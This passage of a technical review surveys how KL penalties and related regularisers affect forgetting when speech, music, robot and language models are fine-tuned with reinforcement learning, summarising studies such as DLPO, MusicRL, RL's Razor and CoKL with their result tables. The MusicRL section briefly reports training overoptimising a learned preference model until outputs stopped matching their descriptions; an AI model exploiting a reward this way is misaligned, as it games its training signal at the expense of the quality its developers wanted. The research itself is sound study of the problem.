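The policy kept all of its ability to match the shape when trained with the penalty, but lost most of it when trained without. This is some of the strongest evidence in any field that a KL penalty can preserve an ability the reward ignores. The conditions were favourable because every training prompt called for that ability, whereas InstructGPT's customers seldom asked for translations from French. A sequence that folds wrongly is improbable under the reference model for that shape, so the penalty rises at once. The stability and folding results are predictions by neural networks, and Wang and colleagues left laboratory tests to future work.

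### Speech

A diffusion model for speech can generate the sound wave directly, with tens of thousands of values per second. In *DLPO*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one such model, WaveGrad 2, which had been trained on 24 hours of recordings of one woman's voice. The reward came from UTMOS, a network that predicts how listeners would rate the speech from 1 to 5. They also checked the quality with a separate network, NISQA, and measured how many words speech-recognition software got wrong.

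The paper that introduced DLPO compared KL penalties with a term taken from pretraining. DLPO adds noise to a generated recording, has the policy predict the noise, and subtracts the prediction error from the reward.

| | UTMOS | NISQA | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.90 | 3.74 | 1.5 |
| No penalty (DDPO) | 2.69 | 2.96 | 2.1 |
| KL penalty in the loss (DPOK) | 3.18 | 3.76 | 1.1 |
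| KL penalty in the reward | 3.02 | 3.73 | 1.3 |
| Diffusion loss in the reward (DLPO) | 3.65 | 4.02 | 1.2 |
| Real recordings | 4.20 | 4.37 | – |

Without a penalty, the speech became noisy and even the UTMOS score fell, although training was meant to raise it. Overoptimisation would have raised the score, so it can't explain the fall, and the penalties seem to have helped the training itself work.

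The diffusion loss gave clearly better quality scores than either KL penalty, but the comparison used a weight of 1 for every method, and the same weight can restrain the policy more under one method than another. Training on the diffusion loss without any quality reward reached a UTMOS of 3.16, about the same as DPOK. At this weight, the KL penalty may have restrained the policy too much for it to learn from the reward.

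Chen and colleagues cite InstructGPT's pretraining mix as a motive for the pretraining-loss term in DLPO. InstructGPT trained on real text, but DLPO's published algorithm computes the loss on audio the policy generates. The result favours the pretraining loss as a regulariser, but doesn't show that adding real data helps.

Eleven people also listened to 20 pairs of recordings. They preferred DLPO to the original model in 67% of comparisons, preferred the original in 14% and heard no clear difference in 19%. The test used an earlier version of DLPO and included no recordings from the KL-penalised models, so the evidence for DLPO's advantage over those models comes from the automatic scores.

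### Music

*Sequence Tutor* rewarded melodies for following textbook rules. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) replaced the rules with learned rewards and used them to fine-tune MusicLM, a Google model that generates music from a description. MusicLM generates audio as tokens, so the KL penalty can be computed directly instead of through a bound. In pretraining, MusicLM learned things the rewards leave out, such as how instruments sound together.

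One version, MusicRL-R, was trained on automatic scores for sound quality and for how well the music matched the description. Another, MusicRL-U, was trained with a reward model fitted to 300,000 choices by users, who heard two clips and picked the one they preferred. That reward model predicted only 60% of held-out choices correctly. The researchers agreed with the users' choices equally often, so much of the disagreement probably reflects taste.

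MusicRL-RU combined the two by continuing to train MusicRL-R on the users' preferences. For this stage, Cideron and colleagues made MusicRL-R the reference model. A penalty measured from the original MusicLM would have pulled against the improvements already made. Experienced listeners then rated clips for 101 prompts:

| | Preferred to MusicLM (ties excluded) | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
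| MusicLM | – | 3.07 |
| MusicRL-R | 83% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-U | 74% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-RU | 87% | 3.82 |

Even with the penalty, the researchers needed to stop training early. It began to overoptimise the preference model in under 2,000 steps, and further training could drastically reduce how well the output matched the description. They chose which saved versions to use by looking at the scores and listening to the output. They also plotted rewards against KL divergence as a proxy for how much of the original model's ability remained, but did not test those abilities separately or report a run without the penalty. Without such a run, the ratings show that the whole procedure worked but not how much the penalty contributed.

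### Robots

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "open the drawer", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers first train it to imitate demonstrations, then improve it with reinforcement learning. The reference model encodes how to carry out the tasks, and a policy that strays from it early in training may succeed too rarely to learn from the reward.

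Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, compared a KL penalty with continued imitation of the demonstrations. They trained OpenVLA, an open model that outputs movements as tokens, in simulation. The penalty was KL(π_ref || π), computed in the situations that the policy encountered. The reference model was a version with more training on demonstrations than the policy's starting point, which is the usual reference. The penalty therefore pulled the policy towards a better model instead of keeping it close to where it started. The weight β stayed at 0.6 for the first 100,000 steps, then fell to zero by step 300,000, so most of the million steps had no penalty.

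| | Success on familiar tasks | Success on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 82% | 62% |
| PPO | 75% | 64% |
| PPO starting from the reference model | 87% | 69% |
| PPO with imitation of demonstrations | 91% | 74% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 93% | 77% |
| PPO, twice as many steps | 92% | 77% |

The KL penalty halved the training needed and did slightly better than the demonstrations. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that the reference model's full set of probabilities carries more information than a single demonstrated movement. The penalty also applies in every situation the policy reaches, including those the demonstrator never met. But the study had only one or two training runs per setting, so a three-point difference could be chance. With β at 0.1, success fell to 68% and 52%, worse than with no penalty, which is hard to explain except by noise or an unlucky setting.

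Keeping β constant gave 86% and 75%, so the penalty was most useful as temporary guidance. It may need to last longer in other settings. Poyarkov and colleagues cite Video PreTraining, a 2022 project in which performance without a KL penalty improved at first and then collapsed, which the project's researchers attributed to forgetting.

Imitation has a clearer advantage when the robot will work somewhere other than where it trains. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, ran reinforcement learning in simulation, where practice is cheap, and added a supervised loss on 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task. They then tested the policies on a real robot arm:

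| | Real demonstrations only | Real and simulated demonstrations | With reinforcement learning and the real-data loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| π0.5 | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

Removing the real-data loss from the reinforcement learning stage substantially reduced π0.5's real-world success at picking up and placing objects. With no real data at any stage, success was 6.3%. Shi and colleagues did not try a KL penalty, but one measured only on simulated images would not directly measure a loss of skill on real ones. InstructGPT's penalty had the same limitation, and mixing in pretraining data largely made up for it. The robot results come from one trained model per condition and a few dozen trials per task, though the gains are large.

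Some robot policies generate movements by diffusion. In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned such policies on human preferences, for example to keep a robot out of certain areas. They used DPOK's bound for the KL penalty. The new reward may not measure success at the original task, such as pushing a block, so a policy could score well by avoiding the forbidden area and never moving the block. In simulated pushing and stacking tasks, they found that the KL penalty prevented overfitting to the preferences and helped the policy keep its original skill.

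Developers can also train a policy towards the tilted distribution without calculating any divergence. *VLAW* (2026) derives its training rule from the KL-penalised optimum, π_ref exp(A/β), where A is an action's advantage. The policy then learns by weighted imitation, with more weight on actions with a higher advantage.

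## What preserves earlier abilities: experiments of 2025 and 2026

InstructGPT's β sweep suggested that raising β is an unreliable way to preserve abilities, but it covered only one small model and two benchmarks. By 2025, open models and automatic rewards let other groups study the question over dozens of training runs. Their results bear on three claims, with the weakest evidence for the last: that a policy with a small KL divergence from its starting model forgets less, that on-policy training keeps this divergence small, and that an explicit penalty adds further protection.

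### Learning new tasks without a penalty

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on each of four tasks. Three tasks used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model and covered mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. In the fourth, the robot model OpenVLA learned to pick up a can in simulation. Reinforcement learning used a pass-or-fail reward and a KL coefficient of zero. The example solutions for supervised fine-tuning came from other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry.

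A model that learns little usually forgets little, so comparing one run of each method would be unfair. Shenfeld and colleagues instead trained dozens of models with different settings and compared how much earlier ability each method could preserve at a given accuracy on the new task. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including common sense, general knowledge and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. As accuracy on the new task rose, the old scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. They fell most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains in accuracy came with large drops in the old scores.

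Benchmark scores can fall because the style of a model's answers has changed, which may explain some of InstructGPT's lower scores. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

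To find out what determines forgetting, the researchers built a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They trained a small network on 500 pictures of clothing and 500 handwritten digits. The network had to name the type of clothing, but for digits it only had to get even or odd right. Any even digit was a correct answer for a picture of a 6, for example, so many different policies could score perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

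They plotted this loss against KL(π_0 || π) on the digit pictures, where π_0 is the starting network. Supervised and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve. The researchers also tried other measures of change:

| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL(π_0 \|\| π), forward KL | 96% |
| KL(π \|\| π_0), reverse KL | 93% |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 80% |
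| Change in internal activations | 52–55% |
| Change in weights | 34–58% |

For the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation. The usual penalty is reverse KL. The two directions did almost equally well in the small task, but Shenfeld and colleagues give no figure for reverse KL in language models.

In these experiments, divergence measured only on the new task surprisingly predicted damage to performance on other tasks. The two usually grew together, probably because the tasks share weights, though the researchers acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism. The correlation also can't show that forcing the divergence down would prevent the damage.

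### Training on the closest correct answers

The researchers got more direct evidence by working out which correct labels were closest to the starting network's own answers and using them for supervised training. Suppose that for a picture of an even digit, the network answers 0 with probability 0.1, 4 with probability 0.4, and an odd digit the rest of the time. The closest policy that is always right keeps the ratio between the correct answers, so it gives 0 with probability 0.2 and 4 with probability 0.8. Its reverse KL from the starting network is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Labelling every even digit 0, as one of the ordinary supervised datasets did, gives a divergence of log 10, or 2.30 nats.

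The network trained on these "oracle" labels forgot less than the networks trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended on the distribution that the network learned rather than on the training algorithm. These results are stronger evidence than the correlation, but they come from a network with three layers.

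The paper's appendix defines the oracle by forward KL. This would be infinite for any labels that are always right, because the starting network gives wrong answers some probability. The labels in the example minimise reverse KL. When rewards are 0 or 1, the tilted distribution approaches these same labels as β falls towards zero, so a KL-penalised objective with a small β has nearly the same optimum as the oracle.

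### Why on-policy training stays close

Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning uses the policy's own outputs and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two features on the chemistry task, and the use of the policy's own outputs proved to be the important one. A method that trained only on the policy's own correct answers retained about as much as GRPO, while one that learned from right and wrong answers written by other models forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

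They also prove that with pass-or-fail rewards, policy-gradient training converges to the policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy among those that always succeed. The proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of policies that generally doesn't include neural networks, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL, which people usually expect to preserve more of a distribution than reverse KL. Chen and colleagues simulated both with bell curves. In the target distribution, a curve centred at −3 represented old knowledge and one at 3.5 the new task.

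When the policy was a single bell curve, forward KL preserved slightly more of the old ability than reverse KL, as usually expected. By the time the policy's overlap with the new curve had grown by 0.9, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 with forward KL and by 0.70 with reverse KL. But when the policy also had a second curve, starting at 0.5, the loss was 0.12 with forward KL and close to zero with reverse KL, which moved the second curve to the new task and left the old one almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the policy with two curves because it already contains many kinds of text.

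The forward-KL policy in this simulation was trained only on samples from the new task, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. That data didn't represent the old curve, so the policy may have lost the curve as much because of the missing data as because of the direction of the divergence. A forward KL penalty would take the old curve into account, so the simulation isn't evidence against using one.

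On real models the difference between the methods was large. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the number game Countdown. They then tested each model on the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety benchmarks. Supervised training used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and GRPO had a β of 0.05. The table gives changes in percentage points:

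| Model and new task | Gain, supervised | Loss elsewhere, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Loss elsewhere, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

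### A good target is not enough

Chen and colleagues also had each starting model write five answers to every prompt, then fine-tuned it on the correct ones. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, and its KL divergence from the starting model reached 39.3 nats. With GRPO, the same model lost 0.3 points and its divergence reached 4.1 nats. Training on a model's own correct answers should cause little forgetting if samples are unlimited, because the answers would then have exactly the distribution that the oracle labels represent.

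The likely reason is that the model overfitted to a small, fixed set of answers that it saw more than once. Lowering the learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after more passes through the data. Generating new answers at the start of each pass let the model match the accuracy of supervised training with little or no forgetting. The data therefore has to be fairly recent, but it doesn't have to come from the current policy at every step.

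In these experiments, KL divergence was a less reliable predictor of forgetting. Across all models, methods and tasks, KL(π_0 || π) had a correlation of 0.52 with the loss of performance on other tasks, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. GRPO moved the small Llama model 70.6 nats on Countdown without any loss on other tasks, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own MMLU answers moved only 3.0 nats and lost 14.0 points. A KL divergence that is safe on one task may therefore not be safe on another. Countdown may allow more variation in how a model writes its working.

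### What an explicit penalty added

Chen and colleagues repeated their GRPO runs without the KL penalty (β = 0). The balance between learning and forgetting was about the same as with β = 0.05, except for Llama models trained on IFEval, where the penalty may have helped. They conclude that the penalty doesn't explain why reinforcement learning causes so little forgetting.

The result is unsurprising, because with rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum at β = 0.05 is practically the same as the closest policy that is always correct. By Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem, unpenalised training should reach that policy too. If on-policy training behaves as the theorem describes, a penalty this weak makes little difference. The experiment doesn't show what happens with a learned reward model, much longer training or a larger β.

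### Losses that an average hides

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much more forgetting in *CFA*. They trained Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read images and text, on one of three tasks: finding a path through a grid, answering questions about medical images, or solving visual puzzles. They then tested ten other abilities and reported the largest loss as a percentage of the starting score.

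The worst case was a 2-billion-parameter model trained on the medical questions with GRPO and no penalty. Its accuracy at counting objects fell from 82.5% to 26.9%, a relative drop of 67%. All ten scores fell, by 36% on average, so this loss would have been hard to miss. The paper emphasises losses that averages hide. After one GRPO run on the path-finding task, for example, the average score rose by 0.4% while counting fell by 40.5%. Of 68 runs that learned their new task well enough to compare, 20 had an average loss below 5% but lost more than 20% on at least one benchmark.

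A standard KL penalty on the training prompts gave mixed results. With the medical task, the largest losses were:

| Model | GRPO without penalty | GRPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 67.4% | 36.0% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 56.6% | 25.6% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 13.4% | 52.7% |

The penalty roughly halved the largest loss for Qwen and InternVL, but Gemma's largest loss was four times as large with the penalty as without it. Most of the paper's settings had only one training run, and the researchers tuned the penalty and learning rate for Qwen but not for the other two models. The results still show that a penalty that protects one model may not protect another. With the penalty, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL lost at most 7.6% to 14.2%, depending on the task, which was less than with any other standard method that learned the tasks well.

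Kumar and colleagues also trained four text-only models, which forgot far less, so part of the disagreement with earlier work probably comes from testing models that process images.

### When the starting model can't do the new task

A more basic difference is that Shenfeld and colleagues' network had learned both the handwritten-digit and clothing tasks before fine-tuning, while Kumar and colleagues' network had learned only the clothing task. Theirs could therefore tell odd digits from even ones only 52.4% of the time at the start, about as often as by guessing. Reinforcement learning without a penalty raised this to 98.7% but lowered accuracy on clothing from 88.7% to 16.7%. Kumar and colleagues also trained for 20 passes through the data, compared with one or two in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment.

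On-policy training can stay close to the starting model only if there is a good policy nearby. Chen and colleagues' simulation is consistent with this, since reverse KL also began to damage the old curve when they put the new task further from the policy's second curve. Some of the Qwen3-VL runs show the same pattern. The 4-billion-parameter model could already solve 27.6% of the path-finding problems, and no other benchmark score fell by more than 1.2% after GRPO. The 2-billion-parameter model started at 3.5%, and its counting score fell by 40.5%.

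Starting skill only partly explains retention. Across all nine combinations of model size and task, the correlation between them was only about 0.4. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 49.8% of the medical questions correctly before training, but training on them still caused a loss of at least 25% on another benchmark. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on those questions encourages memorising answers, while path-finding requires a procedure that the model can refine.

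### Measuring the divergence on other inputs

Kumar and colleagues also come close to testing a KL penalty on text other than the training prompts, which InstructGPT's experiments did not do. They add "anchors", inputs on which the policy has to keep predicting what the starting model predicted. They recommend using 1,280 anchors, each a sequence of 2,048 tokens chosen at random. The text is meaningless, but the starting model still assigns probabilities to the next token, and those probabilities depend on the same weights as its useful abilities.

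Their method, Content-Free Anchoring (CFA), replaces KL with a comparison of embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent tokens. At each position it computes the average embedding of the next token under each model and penalises

‖ Σ_v π(v) e_v − Σ_v π_ref(v) e_v ‖² / d

where e_v is the embedding of token v and d is its length. Unlike KL, this penalty barely changes if the policy swaps the probabilities of two tokens with nearly identical embeddings. The method also gives more weight to positions where the starting model is choosing among a few plausible tokens.

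For path-finding with the 2-billion-parameter model, the published scores allow a comparison of different restraints:

| Restraint | Largest loss on another benchmark | Path-finding accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, KL on training prompts | 33% | 75.7% |
| GSPO, no restraint | 28% | 78.7% |
| GSPO, KL on selected real examples | 15% | 82.9% |
| GSPO, KL on random tokens | 15% | 84.2% |
| GSPO, weighted KL on random tokens | 6% | 91.9% |
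| GSPO, CFA on random tokens | 3% | 87.0% |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO. Measuring unweighted KL on random tokens roughly halved the largest loss of an earlier ability without reducing accuracy on the new task. Counting accuracy was 70.5% with this method and 71.3% with no restraint, so the benefit came from other abilities. The standard error on the counting test is about four points, so the smaller differences in the table are also uncertain.

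With CFA, the largest loss in each of the nine combinations of model size and task was between 0.1% and 9.1%, while every standard method tested on all nine lost at least 36% in at least one. CFA added about 11% to the time of each GSPO training step, compared with 37% for the usual KL penalty. The starting model processes the anchors once, before training, and the software stores the results.

Real examples can still protect particular abilities better. On six additional benchmarks, anchors made from real data preserved the model's ability to read text in images, which the examples covered, but not its ability to understand diagrams, which were missing from them. The paper's theory also predicts that random anchors can't protect abilities so close to the new task that learning the task interferes with them.

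### Forgetting within a single task

A policy can also forget solutions to the kind of problem it is training on. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, measure this by tracking each test problem separately. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time at the start, 70% at its best and 40% at the end, its attained gain is 50 points and its unrecovered loss is 30, for a net gain of 20. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics without a penalty, the average attained gain was 28.2 points and the average unrecovered loss was 17.5, so accuracy rose by only 10.7 points, from 23.7% to 34.4%.

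Shen and colleagues attribute part of this loss to the order in which GRPO learns. When the replies in a group are all right or all wrong, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. The problems it learns from therefore change as it improves. To isolate this effect, they saved successful solutions from a GRPO run and used them to fine-tune two copies of the starting model, one in the original order and one in random order. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics, the unrecovered loss was 7.9 points with the original order and 3.6 with the shuffled order. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts was 51.9% with the original order and 59.4% with the shuffled order.

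This is compatible with the finding that on-policy data protects earlier abilities, because the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues tested average accuracy on other tasks, while Shen and colleagues looked for lost solutions to the same kind of problem. A model can keep its general knowledge and still stop producing solutions that were already rare.

Shen and colleagues tried reference-model penalties with β at 0.001 and 0.01. The starting models could already solve more than 80% of coding problems within 64 attempts. The larger β preserved most of this coverage but sharply limited the gain in first-attempt accuracy. The starting models had more left to learn in mathematics, where both values limited the gain and left more unrecovered loss than the researchers' own remedy. At high learning rates, the penalty didn't reliably prevent training from collapsing.

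A fixed reference model can't protect what the policy learns later. If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time and training raises this to 60%, a slide back to 1% reduces the penalty. The researchers therefore stored the policy's past correct solutions and kept training on some of them, especially those for problems it had recently often failed to solve. This minimises the forward KL from the stored solutions to the policy. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose to 41.3%, compared with 34.4% under standard training. Its chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts fell only from 77.3% to 75.5%, while standard training lowered it to 68.8%.

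### How β trades correctness for closeness

When a program can check the answers, a KL penalty can treat right and wrong ones differently. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts by dividing the forward KL into three parts. With Z for the probability of a correct answer, and + and − marking the distributions among correct and incorrect answers,

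KL(π_ref || π) = KL(Z_ref || Z) + Z_ref KL(π_ref⁺ || π⁺) + (1 − Z_ref) KL(π_ref⁻ || π⁻)

The first term compares only how often the two models are right. If the reference model is right 20% of the time and the policy 80%, this term is 0.83 nats even when the policy has kept the relative frequencies of all the correct answers. The penalty therefore discourages the improvement developers want. The last term discourages the policy from changing the kinds of mistakes it makes, though these mistakes seldom need preserving.

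The paper derives how often the best policy is correct at each β. With reverse KL,

log( Z / (1 − Z) ) = log( Z_ref / (1 − Z_ref) ) + 1/β

and with forward KL,

Z = ( 1 − β + √( (1 − β)² + 4β Z_ref ) ) / 2

For a reference model that is right 20% of the time, the formulas give:

| β | Correct at the optimum, reverse KL | Correct at the optimum, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | more than 99.99% | 99.2% |
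| 0.1 | 99.98% | 92.2% |
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 44.7% |

Because correct answers earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps their original proportions at any β, so a small reverse KL penalty should preserve their variety with almost no loss of accuracy. Training didn't achieve this in Shen and colleagues' runs, at least on mathematics, where coverage fell short with both values of β. A weaker penalty does less to correct chance losses of rare solutions, while a stronger one starts to reduce accuracy, as it did on coding.

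### Penalising changes among correct answers only

The paper's own method, Correctness-Conditioned KL Regularization (CoKL), keeps only KL(π_ref⁺ || π⁺). The policy can become correct more often without penalty, as long as it doesn't favour some correct answers over others more than the reference model did. The researchers first tested CoKL on a small simulated problem with several correct answers. They varied each method's coefficient and compared policies that were correct about 96% of the time. CoKL preserved more of the different correct answers than forward KL, reverse KL or an entropy bonus.

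They then trained Qwen3 models on mathematics, followed by general chat. Before the chat stage, the reference model generated answers to a separate set of problems, and the researchers stored the correct ones. During chat training, CoKL raised the probability of these stored answers and lowered that of the policy's own correct answers to the same problems, so that their overall probability was left to the reward. In the results, 100 for mathematics means no forgetting and 0 means as much as without a penalty, while 100 for chat means as much improvement as without a penalty:

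| | 0.6B: maths | 0.6B: chat | 1.7B: maths | 1.7B: chat | 4B: maths | 4B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68 | 85 | 26 | 102 | −340 | 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 | 93 | 73 | 98 | 45 | 102 |
| Forward KL, stored correct answers only | 74 | 95 | 73 | 98 | 43 | 104 |
| CoKL | 72 | 101 | 75 | 101 | 46 | 104 |

The choice between forward and reverse KL made more difference than CoKL's refinement. Models trained with forward KL retained more mathematical ability at every size, and much more at the two larger sizes. This is consistent with forward KL's stronger push to restore answers that the policy has nearly stopped giving. With reverse KL, the 4-billion-parameter model forgot over four times as much as it did without a penalty. This ratio would exaggerate the damage if the unpenalised model had forgotten only a little, but reverse KL clearly didn't help.

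Training with forward KL on stored answers is a kind of rehearsal. Li and colleagues do this in DPH-RL, the method from *The Choice of Divergence*, to keep a reasoning model's solutions varied. CoKL retained about as much mathematical ability as rehearsal on correct answers and did slightly better on chat, most clearly in the smallest model.

CoKL's results still depend on its coefficient. The researchers tried 0.1, 1 and 10 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With 0.1 the model forgot more mathematics, and with 10 it improved less in chat, so they used 1. They also tried adding a term meant to keep the policy's accuracy on the old problems from falling. This lowered the chat score at all three model sizes and did not consistently preserve more mathematics.
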